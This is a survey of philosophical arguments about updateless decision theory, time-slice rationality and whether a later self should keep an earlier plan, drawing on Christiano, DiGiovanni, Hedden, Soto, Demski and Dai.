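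A harder problem for DiGiovanni comes from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Researchers toss a coin and put Sleeping Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell one awakening from another. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is favourable. When she wakes, she uses the self-indication assumption and concludes that tails is twice as likely as heads. As a follower of EDT, she also counts the $6 twice, since she will choose the same way at both awakenings. The second bet then seems worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19 ≈ $1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 however the coin lands.

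DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she can only accept or refuse the bet she is offered when she wakes, and she judges it to be a good one. He sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday.

Christiano usually explains such a conflict as a change in what the person cares about. That explanation doesn't apply here, because an impartial Beauty wants the same thing on Sunday and on Monday. Finnveden makes this point about the calculator bet and similar cases, and calls the losses "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors".

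Refusing to update can also lead to miscounting. In a case adapted from DiGiovanni's, an organiser tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the organiser gives a red jacket to one of ten people, picked at random. If it lands tails, all ten get one. Anyone with a jacket may take a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose a person with a jacket considers only their own money and gives heads and tails equal weight, because somebody was bound to get a jacket. They value the deal at $2. But before the toss, a policy of taking it was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. Someone who updates on having a jacket thinks tails is ten times as likely as heads, and rightly refuses the deal.

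Finnveden gives an example that is more damaging to the self-indication assumption. Someone who cares only about a charity can give it $10, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. They adopt a plan to buy the ticket and, if it wins, donate the $100 and then make 1,000 copies of themselves in their current state of mind. Most people in that state of mind would then be in worlds where the ticket won. So, conditional on adopting the plan, they think a win is about 91% likely and value the plan at $91. One reply blames EDT rather than updating, since the plan works only by giving the person good news about where they are. DiGiovanni admits that this kind of behaviour is counterintuitive but thinks it is no worse than other odd results that followers of EDT already accept.

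### Learning mathematics

An updateless agent can respond to evidence it has planned for, as Dai's urn example shows. It is less clear whether such an agent can change its mind by reasoning. One commenter asked Christiano whether giving up updating also meant never revising one's mathematical beliefs.

Another comment describes a case where learning a proof causes a double count. Two independent statements, Y1 and Y2, each have a probability of 50%, and X says that both are true. Half of a person's copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2, and they succeed whenever the statement is true. Someone who proves Y1 now gives X a probability of 50%. They also reason that if X is true, every copy will have a proof and win a bet on X, whereas if X is false, only half will have a proof and lose. So they will risk up to $2 to win $1, although the fair stake was $1 before anyone tried a proof.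 They make this error only if they think that copies who proved Y2 will choose as they do. If they think their choice is correlated only with the choices of copies who proved Y1, they bet correctly.

Finnveden concludes that followers of EDT should apparently keep their prior, but that no real person has a complete and consistent prior to keep. People have to reason to form one, and Finnveden doesn't know which kinds of reasoning are safe. One reply is that if a person needs a belief before they can reason in this way, the copies whose choices are correlated with theirs must share it, so it can't cause double counting. Finnveden finds this plausible but not very robust.

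Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), describes a more general drawback. Suppose the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin in a counterfactual mugging. A person who doesn't know the digit would agree to pay $100 if it is even in return for $1,000 if it is odd. If both are equally likely, this policy has an expected value of $450. If they work out the digit and let their choice depend on it, the version who finds it even will refuse to pay, and that expected $450 is lost. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other situations, often ones the person can't foresee. Any information can present the same trade-off between using it and staying coordinated with the versions of oneself who would have learned something else.

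Soto argues that learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because that decision would itself depend on what one had learned. The trade-off also arises between rivals. In the game of Chicken, each player can be aggressive or give way, and both do worst if both are aggressive. A player who waits to see what the other does, and gives way to aggression, encourages it. Each therefore has a motive to commit to aggression before learning anything about the other, and if both do so, they get the worst outcome.

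One commenter proposed updating on one's own calculations but not on observations, so that thinking clearly never does any harm. An agent that did this would lose the game with the digit of pi, but the commenter doubted that such games were common. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents might not accept the same limit. The example with two proofs also counts against the proposal, because the agent in it goes wrong by updating on a calculation.

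## Whether the later self has reason to keep to the earlier plan

A person who can see that their preferences are about to change may ask whether to prevent it. If they don't prevent it, their later self may ask whether to act as their earlier self would have wished. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Most writers on the subject agree that binding oneself in advance is often worthwhile, but they disagree about what someone should do if they never did so and are already looking at the empty box.

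### Before the change

In the post about the calculator bet, Christiano imagines that he splits into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. At first neither copy knows which one he is. A follower of EDT expects both copies to choose alike, so a rule of pressing is worth

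0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50

to each of them, and even a selfish copy presses. A selfish follower of CDT would not, because his own button can cost him $1 and can never earn him anything. But before the split, when he still cared about both copies, he would have wanted to bind them to press.

Then each copy sees his letter. Nobody cares what B does now, and A must decide whether to give up $1 so that B can have $2. If A cares only about himself, he refuses. Christiano thinks this clearly explains why people should make themselves updateless beforehand, and he finds the explanation fairly uninteresting. Any two agents could benefit from a mutual commitment to value each other's welfare. A and B are exceptionally well placed to make one because they start out as the same person, and it is obvious what a fair agreement would be.

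In the comments on the post about dynamic inconsistency in July 2022, Wei Dai asked Christiano to suppose that, before the bell rings, he could alter his brain so that his future selves kept caring about both copies. Dai asked whether he would do it and whether he should. Christiano replied that he would want to resolve to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but that he had no particular wish to undo changes that had already happened. He was also unsure whether people in general should stop their preferences from changing, unless doing so was very easy, because their choices are related in complicated ways to those of their past and future copies.

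Christiano was more confident about preferences that are about to turn at random into one thing or another. He thought it was worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture instead. Suppose someone cares equally about art and joy, and a coin toss at midnight will leave them caring about only one. They can produce 100 units of either, or 70 units of both. If the change goes ahead, they will produce 100 units of whichever one they then care about, an average of 50 units of each. With mixed preferences, they will produce 70 of each. Before the toss, then, someone who cared only about art and someone who cared only about joy would both prefer the mixture. The person already has mixed preferences, so they only need to keep them. Christiano sees the transparent boxes in the same way, since the person who has not yet looked cares about each possible later self in proportion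 to its probability.

The creature whose preferences change at midnight cannot make that argument. It knows on Monday that it will come to love joy instead of art, so keeping its Monday preferences would benefit only the self that loves art.

Dai found a further difficulty with Christiano's claim that an agent free to modify itself would benefit from a compromise among all the copies that later branch off from it. The modification affects what those copies want. If the agent stops its preferences from changing, its copies will all agree and have nothing to compromise about. The compromise could instead be among the copies as they would have been without the modification, but Dai asked why their wishes should then count. The question matters in practice for the midnight creature, but not for an agent whose present preferences are already the right mixture.

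### Trades, transfers and brainwashing

Another commenter agreed that it would be good to prevent the change in front of the transparent boxes, but doubted that mutually beneficial trades account for much of the benefit. Future selves who can both gain from a deal are probably similar enough to reach it without modification, provided they follow EDT. An example is a version of Christiano's case in which both buttons work and each copy can pay $1 to give the other $2. The table shows what each copy gains if both press.

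| | Average gain, before seeing the letters | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's button works | $0.50 | −$1 | $2 |
| Both buttons work | $1 | $1 | $1 |

When both buttons work, A still has a selfish reason to press his after seeing his letter, as long as he thinks B will reason as he does. He loses that reason if only his button works, because B can then do nothing for him in return.

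According to the commenter, the main other effects of fixing one's preferences in advance are to force transfers from selves who are well placed to help to selves who are well placed to receive help, as with Christiano's button, and to change which selves are likely to exist, as with the transparent boxes. The commenter still thought the results were good on the whole. But they are good by the standards of the person who hasn't yet looked, who has to weigh one future self's gain against another's loss, and some of those selves will predictably do worse.

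This gives some force to a third commenter's complaint. If a person's later self is a different agent, then fixing its values in advance looks a lot like brainwashing someone into agreeing with you. Doing so may be beneficial in a narrow sense, but other people can do the same, and everyone will find it easier to cooperate if they respect one another's preferences by default. A commenter on DiGiovanni's defence of updating made a similar point by asking whether readers would have wanted their ten-year-old selves to have the power to fix their later values.

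In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2012) uses a case of Parfit's that shows how one-sided the power to bind a later self can be. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist and knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out. The young man prefers to sign whatever his older self will do, and the older man prefers to give whatever his younger self did, yet both would rather keep the money than make both gifts. Hedden compares them to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If the young man could bind his older self, however, he would sign the contract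 and forbid the later gift rather than choose the compromise in which neither gives.

Christiano largely accepted the complaint about brainwashing. He thinks a creature with changing preferences should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects those of other agents, and perhaps a little more because they are similar. He leans towards being generous about how human values have drifted over past millennia, since we could have been in those people's place, and cautious about sufficiently new kinds of change. But he considers the transparent boxes an unusually clear case for preventing change, because the earlier preferences are already a reasonable compromise among the possible later selves. The young nobleman's preferences, by contrast, give no weight to what his older self will want. Unlike A, who has learned only a letter, the older man may also have learned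 something about politics in forty years.

Even an agent whose desires never change may do better not to bind itself. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem with a bet at the end. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box. The person can take one box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. They must then bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes they took. Betting that it did wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong, while betting that it didn't wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

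Schwarz considers a form of CDT in which a choice is acceptable only if it still looks best to someone who expects to make it. If several choices pass this test, the agent takes the best of them. A person who makes the two decisions separately takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. A person who has to settle both at once can't settle on that plan. If they expected to follow it, they would believe the opaque box was full, and would see that taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would pay $175. The only plan that passes the test is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. On average this earns $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. These are equally likely, so the plan is worth $75, and the power to bind their later choice costs this person $50. Schwarz calls the situation clearly unusual, because the predictor tends to offer worse options to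 people who have more control, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that a rational agent should always welcome the power to bind itself.

### After the change

Suppose that nobody has been bound to a plan, and A is looking at his letter. Hedden's theory implies that he has no duty to carry out a plan he would have made earlier, because rational requirements apply only to decisions a person can make now. Hedden argues that an option must be something the person can do and believes they can do, and that their options must depend only on their present beliefs and desires, so a sequence of acts spread over forty years is not an option.

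So the nobleman can make both gifts without ever being irrational. Suppose that at 20 he wrongly believes he can settle the matter, and decides to sign the contract and never give to the right. That is the best decision available to him. At 60 he reconsiders and decides to give to the right, which is the best decision by his new standards. If he instead believed all along that he couldn't control his older self, signing was still the best he could do. He makes a mistake only if he rightly believes he can bind his older self but signs the contract without also deciding against the later gift. Hedden still allows that some preferences may be irrational. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple may well be irrational, but not simply because a trader could exploit them over time.

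This is an instance of time-slice rationality. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden describes this as the view that, when judging rationality, a person's relation to themselves at another time is not importantly different from their relation to another person. DiGiovanni applies the view to the transparent boxes. If the earlier self can bind the later one to leave the small box, it should do so, and this requires no updateless theory. But merely intending that the later self leave the box neither binds nor obliges it to do so, just as announcing support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

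One objection is that people always act a little after they form an intention, so nobody could do anything without some duty to follow through. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary cases either nothing relevant changes in between, or the intention itself causes the act, leaving nothing to decide. He also accepts that people get their future selves to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret. But in those cases momentum or conscience makes the later self more willing, and he finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes once he can see what they hold.

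Another objection is that the later self shares the earlier one's values and also wants the large prize. DiGiovanni agrees, but points out that the later self knows what the box holds, and nothing it decides now can make a full box more likely. A defender of UDT might reply that the later self is choosing a policy, and that leaving the small box is the best policy. DiGiovanni thinks this assumes what the defender has to prove, because the policy is best only according to probabilities that the later self no longer has.

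Joe Carlsmith illustrates the opposing intuition with Parfit's hitchhiker, who would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off their own arm if they failed to pay the driver in town. He asks why the hitchhiker shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the hitchhiker's mother, who meets them in town and cares as much as they do about their survival, doesn't burn $5 when a frail and harmless driver demands it. She is very glad of the rescue, but burning the money now would do nothing to bring it about.

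Some philosophers think Hedden goes too far in rejecting norms that apply across time. Justin Snedegar, in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), argues for at least one such norm, which requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. Abelard Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* defends norms on processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden later allowed that there might be requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on what a person thinks at each moment. Even if Snedegar and Podgorski are right, it doesn't follow that A should press. A person can have a duty to complete a vague plan without having a duty to keep to a precise one after learning something that makes it unattractive.

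### Two defences of the earlier plan

The account of UDT as cooperation with one's past self concedes much to this criticism. It starts from the observation that people should commit to refusing blackmail if a predictor would then never threaten them. The general rule of acting as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act becomes a single "great commitment" that covers all such situations. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how to make one's future self act irrationally when that is beneficial.

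A variant of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill shows how much this can demand. Someone must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left box is empty unless a long-dead predictor expected the person to take the right one, in which case it holds a bomb that will burn them to death. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A commitment to take the left box almost certainly saves hours of cleaning, at a tiny risk of burning to death. But this person can see the bomb in the left box, and the great commitment still requires them to take that box, as does FDT.

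On this account, whether anyone could follow the commitment that far is an empirical question, and people do sometimes get up early simply because they told themselves to the night before. DiGiovanni could accept nearly all of this. He agrees that a self who can bind a later self should do so, and even that it may be reasonable to talk oneself into believing in updatelessness. But he worries that people overestimate their power to commit. If they could in fact have decided otherwise, they take the losses of a commitment without getting its benefits. The account also gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to leave the $1,000.

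Abram Demski's more ambitious argument treats a decision theory as a design, rather than as advice to a person at a single moment. One can test the design by building it into an agent and seeing how the agent fares. In the transparent problem, the predictor checks what the design would do with a full box and with an empty one, though the agent will see only one of them. The test is fair to a design if the probabilities the design receives match what happens when it makes the choices. UDT does best on average by this test, but it needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply.

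A follower of CDT or EDT might reply that this answers a different question, since the best design may leave the small box even though the best act for someone who sees an empty box may still be to take the small one. Demski rejects this reconciliation. On this view, something is an agent because its many parts serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide and a heart pumps blood, so good advice to an agent should not set its decisions against one another.

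One way to make this precise is to require that an agent's decisions never leave it with one result when another would be better for at least one of its decision-making selves and worse for none. That rules out the nobleman's two gifts, since both his selves would rather keep the money. It doesn't require A to press, because pressing is worse for A and not pressing is worse for B. Demski also suggests treating some facts as bearing on what the agent ultimately cares about. An agent that wants good results only in the real world can treat the way Omega's coin landed as such a fact, and may then refuse to pay Nesov's mugger. An agent that is certain from the start about what it values acts updatelessly. Demski describes this account as unfinished, but it allows the selfish person to take the $1,000.

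Christiano's answer also depends on what the later self cares about. If A is an altruist and both copies exist, A presses the button because B can do more good with $2 than A can with $1. If A is selfish and both buttons work, he may press because B's choice is correlated with his. If A is selfish and only his own button works, the earlier plan gives him no further reason to press.

### Dai on selfishness and the choice of prior

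Dai sees a problem here for UDT as well as for its critics. In September 2023, he put indexical preferences first in a list of open problems raised by UDT. An agent that follows UDT can care more about one copy than another, but its preferences must stay fixed whatever it observes. A's concern for himself doesn't fit, because it begins when he sees his letter. UDT avoids the problem by assuming that agents have no such preferences, yet humans seem to have them. Dai doesn't think people can just go back to CDT, since anyone who could modify themselves would have an incentive to give up both CDT and their indexical preferences. One commenter replied that it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, so not doing so is a failure of rationality, much like hyperbolic discounting. This is a good argument for making the commitment before the letters appear, but it doesn't give A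 a reason to keep to the plan once he has seen his letter.

Dai had suggested several responses in *Where do selfish values come from?* A person could freeze their selfish values as they now are, which is what an AI with values like these would do if it judged itself by its own theory. But a human might decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and rewind their values to before those changes. Someone who rewound to before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. A person could also keep their unstable values, perhaps because they don't want a way of deciding that is too alien. Dai didn't know which to choose.

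The same difficulty affects probabilities. Dai raised it in March 2024 in a discussion with DiGiovanni, who had said that a person who becomes updateless should use the prior they hold at that time. Suppose someone isn't yet sure about updatelessness but resolves to use today's prior if they ever accept it. If they later do, they may reflect that they would have made the same resolution at 15, with the prior they had then, if they had heard of the idea, and that it was an accident that they hadn't. Dai saw nothing to stop them from correcting that accident by acting as though they had made the resolution at 15.

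In the same comment, Dai pointed out that humans don't run a decision theory with a definite algorithm and goals, so nobody can settle the matter by asking what their theory recommends. Philosophical ideas influence people, and Dai didn't know which prior those ideas would eventually lead them to favour.

DiGiovanni agreed that people don't follow such a theory, but he didn't think this was a mistake. A hypothetical earlier self, choosing a plan before knowing who he was, might call it a mistake for him to update, but he doesn't judge from that perspective. He would stop updating only if he expected the policy to help him in future, and he didn't consider himself bound by a resolution that nobody made.
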